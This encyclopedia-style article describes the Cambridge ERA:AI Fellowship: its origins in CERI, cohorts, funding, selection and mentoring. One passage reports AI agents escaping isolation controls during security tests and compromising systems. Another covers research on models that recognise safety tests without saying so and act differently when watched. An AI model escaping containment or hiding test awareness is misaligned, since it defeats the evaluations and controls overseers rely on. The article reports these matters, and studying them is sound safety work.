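# The ERA Cambridge fellowship in AI safety and governance

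## What the fellowship is and how it grew out of CERI

The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship is a full-time research programme in Cambridge, England, for people who want to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is run by ERA, a Cambridge organisation formerly known as the Existential Risk Alliance. Each fellow spends ten weeks on one research project. An expert mentor from outside ERA gives advice in a weekly call, and a research manager on ERA's staff helps to plan the project and keep it moving. At the end, the fellow presents the work at a symposium and submits a written result, such as a policy brief, a technical report or code with tests.

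The next run lasts from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and applications closed on 13 September 2026. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows receive a stipend of £10,000 for the ten weeks, and ERA plans to accept about 30 to 35 people. It also pays for visas, travel to and from Cambridge and meals during working hours. It expects fellows to work from its office in the city centre, though it sometimes lets a fellow take part remotely. ERA's home page also lists a budget for computing power. A few fellows can stay on afterwards as Research Scholars. ERA's *About the Fellowship* advertises these as funded, full-time positions of six months or more for the strongest fellows.

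ERA has made conflicting statements about lodging. In August 2026, while applications were open, ERA promised on its home page to cover lodging for the whole fellowship. In its answers to applicants, which it updated after the deadline, ERA writes that it neither provides nor guarantees accommodation, that it set the stipend with housing costs in mind, and that it gives fellows guidance on renting in the UK. The later statement is more specific and safer to rely on, so a fellow in 2027 should expect to find and pay for a room.

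ERA works on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its former name referred more broadly to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. AI is one of several possible sources of such risks. Since 2025 the fellowship has had three subject streams. Technical AI safety covers testing, understanding and controlling AI systems. AI governance covers the laws, company rules and international agreements that apply to them. Technical AI governance is technical work that helps people check and enforce such rules, for example by measuring computing power or verifying a developer's claims.

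### From a university project to a separate organisation

The fellowship began inside the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which Nandini Shiralkar founded. Shiralkar, writing under the forum name nandini (2022), said in *Announcing ERA* that CERI started in April 2021, and described it as a project at the University of Cambridge to raise awareness of existential risk and promote research on it. The first summer fellowship followed within months. Its known funding came from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them give existential risk a high priority. The movement's Infrastructure Fund granted $50,450 to the movement's Cambridge group to pay ten fellows. In *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) justified the grant by their impression that similar summer programmes can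 acquaint people with the movement's thinking and let them find out whether research suits them.

CERI advertised a ten-week fellowship from July to September 2022, with a stipend of £5,600, a free room in a Cambridge college, food, travel and weekly mentorship. It hoped for 20 to 30 fellows. A commenter on Shiralkar's later announcement, citing a survey of that summer's programmes, said there were 24 places, and Shiralkar reported that more than 60% of the fellows were undergraduates. Projects could be technical, philosophical or policy-focused, but they had to bear directly on existential risk. CERI said an incredibly successful project would slightly lower the probability of a catastrophe. A secondary goal was for fellows to learn about the field and test their fit for it.

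On 13 December 2022 Shiralkar announced that the fellowship would leave CERI. By then CERI included several projects, some run only by students, while the fellowship also relied on full-time organisers. CERI went back to being a student group, and ERA, a new nonprofit project, took over the fellowship from 2023. The name changed because people kept confusing CERI with CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. One commenter, Chris Leong, would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. Shiralkar answered that a name without a place left ERA free to run a similar programme elsewhere. The fellowship has nonetheless stayed in Cambridge.

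The first summer under the new name was shorter, running for eight weeks from 3 July to 25 August 2023. Fellows received free lodging and a salary equivalent to £31,200 a year, or about £4,800 for the eight weeks. They could work on AI, biosecurity (protection against dangerous diseases and pathogens), climate change, nuclear war or what ERA called meta topics, meaning general questions about existential risk. Before the 2024 fellowship, ERA reported having had over 60 researchers from more than ten countries since 2021. If the earlier summers had ten and 24 fellows, the 2023 cohort must have been at least in the high twenties.

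In 2024 the programme still lasted eight weeks but dropped every subject except AI. ERA suggested projects under four headings from a 2023 report by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risk and rogue AIs. ERA introduced the three streams for the summer of 2025, inviting applications in technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance.

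ERA then added a winter run. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, a call for applicants by one of the incoming research managers, gave the dates as 2 February to 27 March 2026 and still offered free accommodation. The run went ahead, and ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists 26 people, with nine in technical AI safety, ten in technical governance and seven in AI governance. The fellowship returned to ten weeks that summer. C2D3's *ERA*, a University of Cambridge notice, gives the dates as 6 July to 11 September, and ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people.

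The table gives cohort sizes where a figure is available.

| Run | Dates | Length | Subjects | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 (CERI) | — | — | Existential risks | 10 funded |
| Summer 2022 (CERI) | July–September | 10 weeks | Existential risks | 24 places |
| Summer 2023 (ERA) | 3 July–25 August | 8 weeks | AI, biosecurity, climate, nuclear, general topics | — |
| Summer 2024 (ERA) | 1 July–23 August | 8 weeks | AI only | — |
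| Summer 2025 (ERA) | 29 June–24 August | 8 weeks | AI, in three streams | — |
| Winter 2026 (ERA) | 2 February–27 March | 8 weeks | AI, in three streams | 26 |
| Summer 2026 (ERA) | 6 July–11 September | 10 weeks | AI, in three streams | 24 |
| Winter 2027 (ERA) | 18 January–26 March | 10 weeks | AI, in three streams | 30–35 planned |

Pay has risen over the same period, though by less than the headline stipend suggests. Fellows received £560 a week in 2022, £600 in 2023 and about £656 in 2024, the last based on a yearly salary of £34,125. They also had a free room in all three summers, and in 2024 ERA housed the cohort together at Emmanuel College. The 2027 stipend is £1,000 a week without a room, so a fellow is better off than in 2024 only if rent in Cambridge comes to less than the extra £344 or so a week.

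The intended audience has changed too. Up to 2024, CERI and ERA expected the programme to be most useful to students and people early in their careers. ERA now aims the programme at researchers at any stage, and at professionals from law, security, economics and other fields who want to apply their experience to AI.

### The dispute over dropping the other risks

ERA explained the new focus in a brief note at the end of its announcement for 2024. It wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology" and referred people with other interests to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago. A former ERA research manager for AI governance, whom another participant in the discussion calls Moritz, replied that the description had fitted AI just as well in 2023 and asked why ERA was excluding everything else now.

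ERA's answer was based partly on its location. The University of Cambridge had the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Krueger AI Safety Lab, and AI researchers at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ERA's office also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent projects, which made it easy to find mentors and managers who knew AI. ERA gave more weight to the fact that four of the six alumni whose stories it had published were working on AI safety projects after the fellowship. It took this as a sign that newcomers can make a difference sooner in AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change, and said the figure reflected little on fellows from other subjects.

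Moritz doubted that the alumni record was strong enough evidence for narrowing the programme to AI. He recalled that the AI fellows had been significantly more senior on average than the others, some with several years of work experience, so he would expect them to find positions faster regardless of their field. There had also been many more of them, and ERA was comparing absolute numbers. Jobs and funding had grown faster in AI than in nuclear or climate work. The research centres had been in Cambridge for years, he argued, and having a centre for existential risk in general was just as good a reason to keep the programme broad. He also asked whether ERA, which was named after existential risk, would publish a new theory of change (an account of how its activities are meant to achieve its goals) now that it focused on only one source of that risk.

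A second former research manager, who had overseen climate change, gave figures on the problem. ERA and its predecessor had had only seven climate fellows, five of them in 2023, and only about three of those five had been available for work for more than three months. In one of the other non-AI subjects, 75% of the 2022 fellows had since found jobs or doctoral places connected with existential risk from AI, about the same rate as that year's AI fellows. Because the 24 places were spread over several subjects, that 75% may be only three or four people, so it is no better as evidence for a rival conclusion than ERA's six stories are for ERA's. It does weaken the assumption that a fellow had to study AI at Cambridge to work on AI later.

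The climate manager also drew the opposite conclusion from the fellowship's location. London probably had more AI governance talent than Cambridge, the manager argued, but Cambridge brought together people working on different risks, which many fellows had said they found useful. Most of the events the managers had been able to organise there were not about AI, and they still drew people from every subject.

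The best argument for the change nevertheless came from this same critic. AI safety and governance has far more junior posts than the parts of other fields that deal with existential risk, so graduates of a short programme for beginners have jobs to apply for. The manager leaned towards ERA's decision for this reason, but without much confidence, because plenty of posts do not guarantee that the programme makes a large difference to what would have happened without it. Many AI fellows might have entered the field anyway, or have taken a post that someone almost as good would otherwise have filled. Fellows in some other subjects came with weaker ties to existential risk, and ERA may have changed their paths more, though less predictably. Unlike the alumni stories, the argument from jobs does not depend on a handful of careers, but it does not show which group the fellowship had helped most.

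ERA now bases its case more on urgency. In its call for winter 2027, ERA cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI got around isolation controls during internal security tests, reached the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ERA thinks the next two to three years could be critical. It also argues that too little effort has gone into training people who can work across technical and policy questions, which is a narrower version of the mixing that the climate manager had valued.

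### Funding and legal status

Most of the programme's known funding has come from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that has supported it since 2022. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The funder has revised at least one grant amount after publishing it, so the figures should be treated with caution.

Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*, a copy of the funder's record, lists a grant of $509,543 in March 2022 for that summer's program. EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* put the funding at nearly $750,000 as of July 2022. A later reduction would explain the difference, and the next grant was reduced after it was published. Open Philanthropy first published £815,760 for the 2023 fellowship, but its *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* now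 gives £661,720 (about $822,620) and notes that the amount changed in April 2025. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* (2023), from the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates the award to January 2023.

The grant for the AI-only fellowship followed in April 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* gives the amount as £809,000, or about $832,814, but these figures are inconsistent. They imply an exchange rate of $1.03 to the pound, compared with roughly $1.24 and $1.25 for the grants before and after. The figure in pounds is probably an original amount that nobody updated; at $1.25 to the pound, $832,814 would be about £666,000.

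The largest and most recent known award, listed in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*, is £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) for two fellowship programmes on AI risk and a conference on technical AI governance. It accounts for more than half of the four grants' total of about $4.5 million, based on the funder's dollar figures.

ERA's legal form is harder to establish than its funding. In March 2023 ERA described itself as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. A fiscal sponsor receives a project's money and lends the project its legal status. By 2025, ERA's hiring document *Join the Team* described it as a "talent organisation". Populer's company profile, *ERA Cambridge*, describes it as a non-profit programme. Neither description shows whether ERA is now a registered charity, a company or still a sponsored project.

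### Other programmes

According to ERA's *Careers*, the organisation has grown from one fellowship a year in 2025 to five or more programmes a year. Biosecurity has returned, now combined with AI. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* introduced an eight-week programme with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub on biological threats that advances in AI could worsen, and EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* advertised a ten-week run from 6 July 2026. The Frontier AI Security Residency (FASR) supports projects in cybersecurity and hardware verification, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. ERA also held the Technical AI Governance Forum on 16 August 2025. ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* lists the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as partners.

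## How fellows are selected

Applicants for winter 2027 began with a form of mostly short essay questions, which ERA said should take about two hours. ERA planned to invite roughly the top 20% of applicants to a first interview in late September. Those it was most excited about would then have a shorter interview in early October, and ERA would contact their references at the same time. Fellows develop a project and get a mentor only after ERA accepts them, so nobody applies to work with a particular mentor.

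ERA makes the final choice on the application as a whole and does not publish a scoring formula. It tells applicants that it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", meaning they should show how they reached a conclusion and admit what they don't know. Formal research experience helps, but ERA does not require it. Friends who want to work together have to apply separately.

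Anyone who will be 18 by the first day may apply, at any career stage. In 2024, ERA invited "early-career researchers", but it gradually moved away from that focus. In its call for summer 2026, ERA still listed them among its intended applicants, alongside PhD students and professionals changing fields. Undergraduates remain eligible, but they now compete with people who may have worked for a decade or more.

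In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), a successful applicant in the winter 2026 round, reports spending two hours on the form. The first interview had no interviewer; the applicant had 30 seconds to think about a prompt and five minutes to record an answer, with one retake allowed. The second was an hour with a researcher from another organisation, who asked difficult, abstract questions about AI safety and existential risk. ERA has probably changed the format since then, because it describes the second interview for winter 2027 as the shorter one.

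yeedrag believed that about 20% of applicants got past the form, 3% reached the final interview and 1% received an offer. A rejected applicant, commenting under *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, had heard of more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, which also works out at 1%. Neither number comes from ERA, and both may go back to the same rumour. If they are right, about 600 people recorded answers and only about 90 spoke to an interviewer, so the recording did most of the sorting after the form. The commenter went out at that stage and was not used to the format. A recording gives everyone the same conditions, but nobody can ask a follow-up question, which is a drawback for a programme that wants to see how people think.

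### The 2023 round

Only the summer 2023 round, when the fellowship still covered all existential risks, has a detailed public record. Oscar Delaney of ERA published the round's numbers and a list of mistakes in *Hiring Retrospective*, under the forum name OscarD (2023).

Applications were open for 22 days, and more than half arrived within three days of the deadline. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. AI governance drew 167, technical AI safety 127, climate change 100, biosecurity 96, general topics 86 and nuclear war 51. These figures add up to 627, and Delaney does not explain the missing four. Nearly half of the applications were about AI, and ERA dropped the other subjects a year later.

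The form asked for a CV, which ERA gave very little weight, and answers to open-ended questions. Some questions were the same for everyone and covered motivation, reasoning and past experience. Others tested knowledge of the applicant's chosen subject. ERA invited 80 applicants to an interview of about half an hour with the research manager for their subject. The interviews were structured, so each manager asked every candidate in that subject the same questions.

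ERA had planned for about 20 fellows, three or four per subject, and wanted to interview at least three people for each place. It took 31 because it thought so highly of the applications, and made room by letting some fellows work remotely. The 31 were 39% of those interviewed, 4.9% of applications and 5.6% of applicants. The 5.6% is a better guide to a person's chances, because some people applied in two subjects and so count twice in the 4.9%. Offers went out 16 days after the deadline. The cohort had 16 men, 13 women and two people who were non-binary or did not specify, and 19 of the 31 came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

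### How ERA combined the scores

Within each subject, ERA ranked candidates roughly by a weighted average of the written application and the interview, in a ratio of 5 to 3. The application counted for more because it was much longer. If both scores are out of ten, the formula is:

final score = (5 × application + 3 × interview) ÷ 8

ERA weights application and interview scores 5 to 3, so a candidate who is one point behind on the application has to be more than 1.67 points ahead in the interview to overtake. Suppose two candidates are competing for the last place in biosecurity. Ana scores 9 on her application and 6 in her interview, while Ben scores 7 and 9. Ana's final score is (45 + 18) ÷ 8, or 7.88, and Ben's is (35 + 27) ÷ 8, or 7.75, so Ana gets the place. With equal weights, Ben would have won by 8 to 7.5.

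ERA could not use the formula to decide how many places each subject should have, because each subject had different questions and markers. An 8 in climate change did not mean the same as an 8 in AI governance. Staff instead used their judgement to compare the quality of applications across subjects, and divided the places accordingly. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on the standard of applications in their subject and partly on how staff judged that subject against the others.

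### What ERA thought went wrong

ERA told applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 fellows who answered its later survey had spent an average of 6.8 hours, ranging from one hour to 20. Nine of them thought the form slightly too long and eight thought it about right. The survey didn't cover rejected applicants, and if extra hours improve an application, fellows will have spent more time than most applicants. Those who kept to the two hours were probably at a disadvantage. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by someone who applied to ERA and several other fellowships, argues that programmes that are unclear about the time they expect select people with plenty of free time over the best candidates.

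Delaney proposed a slightly shorter form, an honest statement of its length, and perhaps a second stage so that only promising applicants would have to answer all the questions. ERA did add a stage, going from one short interview in 2024 to two interviews in 2025. It is less clear whether the form got shorter, because the stated time of "about two hours" is the same figure that proved unrealistic in 2023. One applicant, yeedrag, did finish in two hours, but had already written polished answers to similar questions for another fellowship and recommends reusing such answers.

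Marking was also uneven. Each marker read whole applications, so an applicant could lose out by getting a strict marker, and a good first answer could make the next seem better than it was. Delaney suggested that one person mark every answer to the first question, another every answer to the second, and so on. He thought marking could then start only after the deadline, and ERA's hiring software did not support this method. Jamie Harris, who runs a programme that had 750 applicants that year, replied that a marker can do one question in batches and return to it later. ERA now reviews applications as they come in, which is compatible with this method, but it has not said whether it adopted it. In its autumn 2025 job adverts, ERA says that research managers evaluate applications but does not describe how.

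ERA had also been vague about whom it wanted. Several applicants were under 18 and would have been legally difficult to hire, and staff considered several others over-qualified. Delaney was unsure how far to correct this, because people would read any description differently, it might be simpler to attract as many applicants as possible and filter them, and filling in the form might itself get people thinking about existential risk. ERA has since stated the age limit in its calls for applications. On experience, it has moved towards attracting more people and filtering them, and its winter 2027 call encourages people to apply even if they are unsure whether they meet the criteria. Senior lawyers, for example, no longer have to worry about being over-qualified, but the call doesn't help them or second-year students judge their chances.

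Some rejected applicants thought ERA had never replied, because spam filters had caught its rejection email, which was full of links to other opportunities. Delaney wanted to warn applicants to check their spam folders and to keep the emails from going there. No public evidence shows whether this worked. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares letters from more than 20 organisations, does not include ERA's. There is also no public evidence about two smaller proposals, practice interviews for staff and a form that enforces its word limits. Delaney also called for an earlier timetable. The winter 2027 schedule leaves more than three months between the second interviews and the first day, which gives fellows from abroad time to get a visa.

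### Whether the interviews improved the choice

Delaney argued that the interviews were worthwhile because they considerably changed the ranking of candidates. Among the people ERA interviewed, those with better applications tended to interview better, but the link was not very strong. He wrote that a very strong link would have given ERA some reason to skip the interviews and choose from the applications alone.

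Joseph Lemien, a commenter, pointed out that this reasoning has a statistical problem called range restriction. Preselection reduces the variation in a sample, so statistics from the sample are biased estimates for the whole population (Le and Schmidt, 2006). ERA interviewed only the 13% or so of applicants with the best written applications. Their written scores were bound to be close together, and small differences between good applications predict little else.

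The effect can be large. Suppose written and interview scores both follow a bell curve and would have a correlation of 0.5 if ERA interviewed everyone. If it interviews only the 13% of applicants with the highest written scores, the standard deviation of those scores is about 43% of that for all applicants, and the correlation falls to about 0.24. A correlation of 0.7 would fall to about 0.39. The modest link that ERA saw among 80 people is therefore compatible with a strong one among all applicants.

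Lemien thought it possible, even likely, that ERA could do without interviews, but range restriction alone does not establish that. ERA had to choose among those 80, and the written scores did little to separate them, whatever the correlation in the full pool. An interview could help if it measured real differences in ability. The reordering that Delaney observed does not show that it did, since drawing lots would have reordered the candidates even more. Because the written scores were bunched together, the interviews probably affected the final ranking by more than their three-eighths weight suggests, and so did any noise in them.

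For a proper test, ERA would need to check whether the interview scores predicted a later measure of performance, such as mentors' ratings of the fellows, better than the written scores did alone. Delaney reports no such comparison.

Research on ordinary jobs gives some support to the way ERA ran its interviews. In *Moving Forward Indirectly*, Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2014) combined 92 estimates of how well interviews predict job performance. After correcting for range restriction, they found a correlation of 0.20 for the least structured interviews, 0.46 at the next level of structure and 0.71 at the level above that. These corrections are disputed. According to HumRRO, an American personnel research organisation, the psychologist Paul Sackett found that researchers had long overcorrected for range restriction, so some published correlations are too high. Even so, his reanalysis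 suggested that structured interviews may be the best single predictor of job performance. ERA's fixed lists of questions were therefore a sensible choice, though an eight-week research project differs from a normal job.

Evidence from MATS, another AI safety fellowship, is less encouraging. An unsigned analysis of its admissions (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Everything in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Range restriction also complicates this result, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and a test that keeps out weak candidates can still appear useless among those who pass.

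### Applicants without good alternatives

ERA left open whether to give some preference to people with no other good option for the summer. Delaney thought this might increase the programme's counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Someone with a research job elsewhere may lose little by being turned down. The former climate manager who questioned ERA's move to AI knew of a few rejected applicants who had found roles in the field anyway.

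The objection is that people may lack alternatives because other programmes judged them weaker. Laura Thomas-Walters and her readers debated this in the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), her audit of 17 programmes including ERA. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that his programme deliberately takes the strongest applicants, since its mentors are volunteers and want to work with the best people. Thomas-Walters replied to another commenter that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to those who only just get in. She considers rankings close to the cutoff little better than chance. If so, ERA could still take the outstanding applicants and favour people who lack alternatives among the borderline ones, with little loss of quality.

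To do that, ERA would have to know what each applicant's alternatives were, and in 2023 it decided against asking. If a poor fallback improved the chances of getting in, applicants would have a reason to hide other offers, and ERA would have trouble checking. Honest applicants would lose places to people who hid their options or guessed what ERA wanted to hear. Delaney raised a related option based on where fellows already lived, which is harder to hide. ERA could count fellows already living in Cambridge as remote, let them use the office sometimes, and give their in-person places to people who would not otherwise be there.

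## How a research project is chosen, mentored and managed

Fellows choose their own research question, as long as it concerns the risks of advanced AI. ERA's list for summer 2026 has seven projects in technical AI safety, eight in technical governance and nine in AI governance. Each entry consists of a title and a short biography, without results, and fellows can still change direction during the programme. Some titles are worded like findings. One technical title, for example, ends with "LLM committees reach defensible targets on their own" (an LLM is a large language model), but the list includes no data to support it.

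### What the three streams study

In the technical safety stream, Nicholas Grabar's project, "Hidden-State Decoding of Evaluation Awareness", deals with a weakness in the safety tests companies use to decide whether to release a model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with ordinary users. Evaluators usually look for signs that a model has recognised a test in its written reasoning, such as a remark that the question looks like a test. That method fails if the model doesn't mention the test.

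Figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggest that this happens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, the newer version had a detection rate of 45.5%, compared with 12.5% for the older one. But the newer version mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

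Grabar's title suggests looking for awareness in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could use these numbers to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, even though the models almost never mentioned being tested. But a difference between two sets of prompts does not prove that a model recognised any particular prompt as a test. To check individual cases, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods on the model's internal states. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, so the problem was still open two months after Grabar's fellowship ended.

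Harper Gibbs's project in the technical governance stream is called "Verifying inference KV cache offloading". Inference means running a trained model. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, to avoid recomputing them. This store, the key-value (KV) cache, takes up memory on the graphics processor (GPU). *WAKMan* (2026), a paper on managing such caches, describes offloading as moving the stored results between the GPU, the main processor and disk.

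Caching saves computation by reusing stored results, which makes it harder for regulators to tell how much work a set of chips is doing. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers separate figures for fresh and cached computation ready for use in AI governance, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already offer them. But those figures come from the companies themselves. Gibbs is mainly interested in building enforcement into hardware, so his project is presumably about how an outsider could check such claims. Joshua Obayomi, in the same stream, asked whether reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes it cheaper to spread training over many sites. If it does, inspectors who look for large data centres will miss more training.

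Prakriti Bandhan, a lawyer, worked on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that regulators presume a company that follows it meets the corresponding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Commitment 4 (reproduced in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, judges its model against them and decides whether to go ahead.

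The hard part is setting the criteria. A company might, for example, have to decide how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and how sure it must be that its model gives less than that. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the code requires measurable risk levels and thresholds but gives too little practical guidance on turning them into a working system. Bandhan set out to write that guidance.

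ERA lists Bandhan under technical governance, although her biography calls her an AI Governance fellow. It also puts a project on UK labour policy in the technical group, so the counts by stream are only a rough guide to the kind of work fellows do. In the AI governance stream, Ari Deller, a philosophy student, worked on defining "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks in the EU code. Darryl Slabe, a former prosecutor, studied when a company should be criminally liable for developing or deploying dangerous AI.

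### From proposal to symposium

A fellow arrives with a rough idea, and a research manager helps turn it into a project. In 2023, this took one to three hours of meetings and one or two hours of reading per fellow before the programme began, according to two of that year's managers, Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, in ERA's account of research management. The manager asked what success would look like, who should be involved, when the work was due and why it mattered. Fellows also had to explain in writing how their findings could reduce a risk. When some later had to change their projects, this explanation helped them see which assumption had failed and where to start again.

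Managers look for a mentor during the same period. ERA now asks about each fellow's background, goals and first ideas before looking for a suitable expert. Fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the match. Most fellows have one main mentor, though ERA sometimes arranges extra advisers for a project that crosses fields.

This order gives fellows more freedom than programmes in which applicants apply to a mentor, but the right expert may be unavailable. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a former fellow at Pivotal, a similar programme in London, recalls that three or four good candidates for mentor were unavailable, and that they did not have a suitable one until near the start of the fellowship. Pivotal applicants now apply directly to mentors. In 2025 ERA advertised for a programme manager whose duties included making sure every fellow had an outside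 mentor before the first day.

The 2023 fellowship lasted eight weeks and had fixed milestones. Fellows submitted an abstract at the end of the first week, presented their progress in the fifth, and spoke at the research symposium in the last, when their final written work was also due (nandini, 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*). The programme is now two weeks longer, so the middle dates have probably moved.

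Between these dates, fellows met their manager every week. ERA's sample agenda for the second week starts with urgent questions, then covers the coming presentation, any change in the fellow's goals, anything else the fellow wants to discuss, and tasks for the next week. Agreeing on tasks every week exposed optimistic plans early, such as one fellow's plan to use software that turned out not to exist.

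### The mentor and the research manager

The mentor advises on the subject of the research, commenting on the fellow's work and suggesting useful literature in a weekly hour-long call. ERA also considers mentors the best people to advise on where and when to publish, and they can introduce fellows to possible collaborators. In 2022, for example, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied how companies that make DNA to order could screen out requests for dangerous sequences. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), their mentor was Lalitha Sundaram, one of its researchers.

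Besides helping with the plan, the research manager solves practical problems and steps in when communication with the mentor breaks down. Managers who know the field also give feedback on the research. One manager, writing in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, described thinking up research questions and carrying out experiments as part of the job, so the division of roles is not strict.

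Most fellows in 2023 found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their project with their mentor than with their manager. Some, though, told ERA that their manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped their work. Others mostly valued their manager's encouragement, quick comments on drafts or reminders of their original goals. Räuker and Futerman thought the manager's value depended partly on how available and involved the mentor was. If so, a good manager can partly make up for a busy mentor, but only if the manager knows enough about the subject.

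Managers can also affect what happens to finished work. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow says they decided to focus on getting research in front of people at leading AI companies because of advice from a manager, speakers and other fellows. ERA selected the testimonials it published, so they do not show how often managers have this effect.

### How many fellows one manager can support

ERA's 2023 managers estimated how long they spent on each task. Each fellow needed a one-hour meeting and half an hour of preparation every week. Feedback on work took up to another half hour, conversations about ideas and careers up to an hour, and informal talk up to an hour in person and half an hour on Slack. Together these tasks took 1.5 to 4.5 hours per fellow per week. This total excludes work before the programme and comments on the final output.

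In September 2025 ERA advertised for managers to oversee up to 15 projects or fellows each. For illustration, 15 fellows would take between 22.5 and 67.5 hours a week at the 2023 rates, though few managers would spend the maximum on every fellow. Even the minimum exceeds the 10 to 20 hours offered in the part-time version of the job. A full-time manager working 40 hours could give each fellow at most two hours and 40 minutes.

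Fifteen fellows per manager is not unusual in the field. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a job notice from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a manager who meets weekly with each of 10 to 15 fellows. But supervisors at GovAI have the main responsibility for commenting on the research. An ERA manager could handle a similar number by leaving most of the feedback to mentors, but this would hurt fellows whose mentors are hard to reach.

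ERA seems to have moved towards smaller groups. *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, a spring 2026 listing that matches ERA's earlier notice in location and pay, describes a role supporting five to eight projects in about 5 to 20 hours a week. ERA now lists seven managers for the AI fellowship: two for technical safety, two for technical governance and three for AI governance. If all seven work on the winter 2027 run, each will have four or five fellows, close to the 2023 ratio.

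| Staffing | Fellows per manager | Hours per manager per week at 2023 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023: 31 fellows, six subject managers | about 5 | 8–23 |
| September 2025 job notice | up to 15 | 22.5–67.5 at the maximum |
| Spring 2026 listing | 5–8 | 7.5–36 |
| Winter 2027 plan: 30–35 fellows, seven managers | 4–5 | 6–23 |

The number of fellows per manager will vary by stream. ERA expects 8 to 12 fellows in each stream, so the two technical safety managers could have up to six each, while the three AI governance managers would have at most four. Part-time managers would still have little time for anything beyond the basic meetings if several fellows ran into trouble in the same week.

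### Events and the 2023 survey

Fellows also attend talks and workshops. In 2023 ERA ran 34 speaker events in eight weeks, according to the main count in ERA's review of that summer, by Futerman and Shiralkar. The programme opened with two days on existential risk, including sessions on its history and ethics, forecasting methods and how to review literature. Later speakers included Rose Gottemoeller, formerly of NATO, on negotiation, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on making AI systems safe. There were also discussion groups and a trip to Oxford.

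ERA invited supporters and critics of effective altruism, told fellows it had no official position on most questions and encouraged them to challenge speakers. Futerman and Shiralkar thought this helped create an open atmosphere, but acknowledged that the particular fellows and managers also mattered and that the culture might be hard to reproduce.

In a survey after the programme, fellows rated the knowledge they had gained at 8.4 out of 10 on average, the events at 7.7 and research skills at 7.1. In their comments, fellows often credited the opening workshop and a reading group for this knowledge. People new to existential risk seemed to benefit most from the workshop. The events as a whole helped broad projects more than narrow ones.

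ERA ran the survey itself and reports that most fellows replied. Räuker and Futerman warned that dissatisfied fellows may have been less likely to answer. The ratings also measure what fellows felt they had learned, without testing their knowledge or skill before and after. They are more useful for comparing parts of the programme than for judging it as a whole. The lower score for skills fits the written comments, in which many fellows said they lacked training suited to their projects.

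### Problems in 2023 and later changes

ERA has since changed several things fellows criticised. No comparable survey of a later cohort appears to be public, so it is unclear how well the changes have worked.

The most common complaint about how events were organised was short notice. ERA often put an event in a calendar without announcing it clearly. One fellow rated the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. Late planning made it easier to fit in busy speakers, though. Some fellows also found urgent messages and the way staff approached possible mentors unprofessional. ERA was a small team then. In June 2026 it advertised for a director of operations to build more structured systems as it grew to 15 to 20 or more staff, and it now lists one, along with an events associate. These hires address the probable cause, although ERA has more programmes to run than in 2023.

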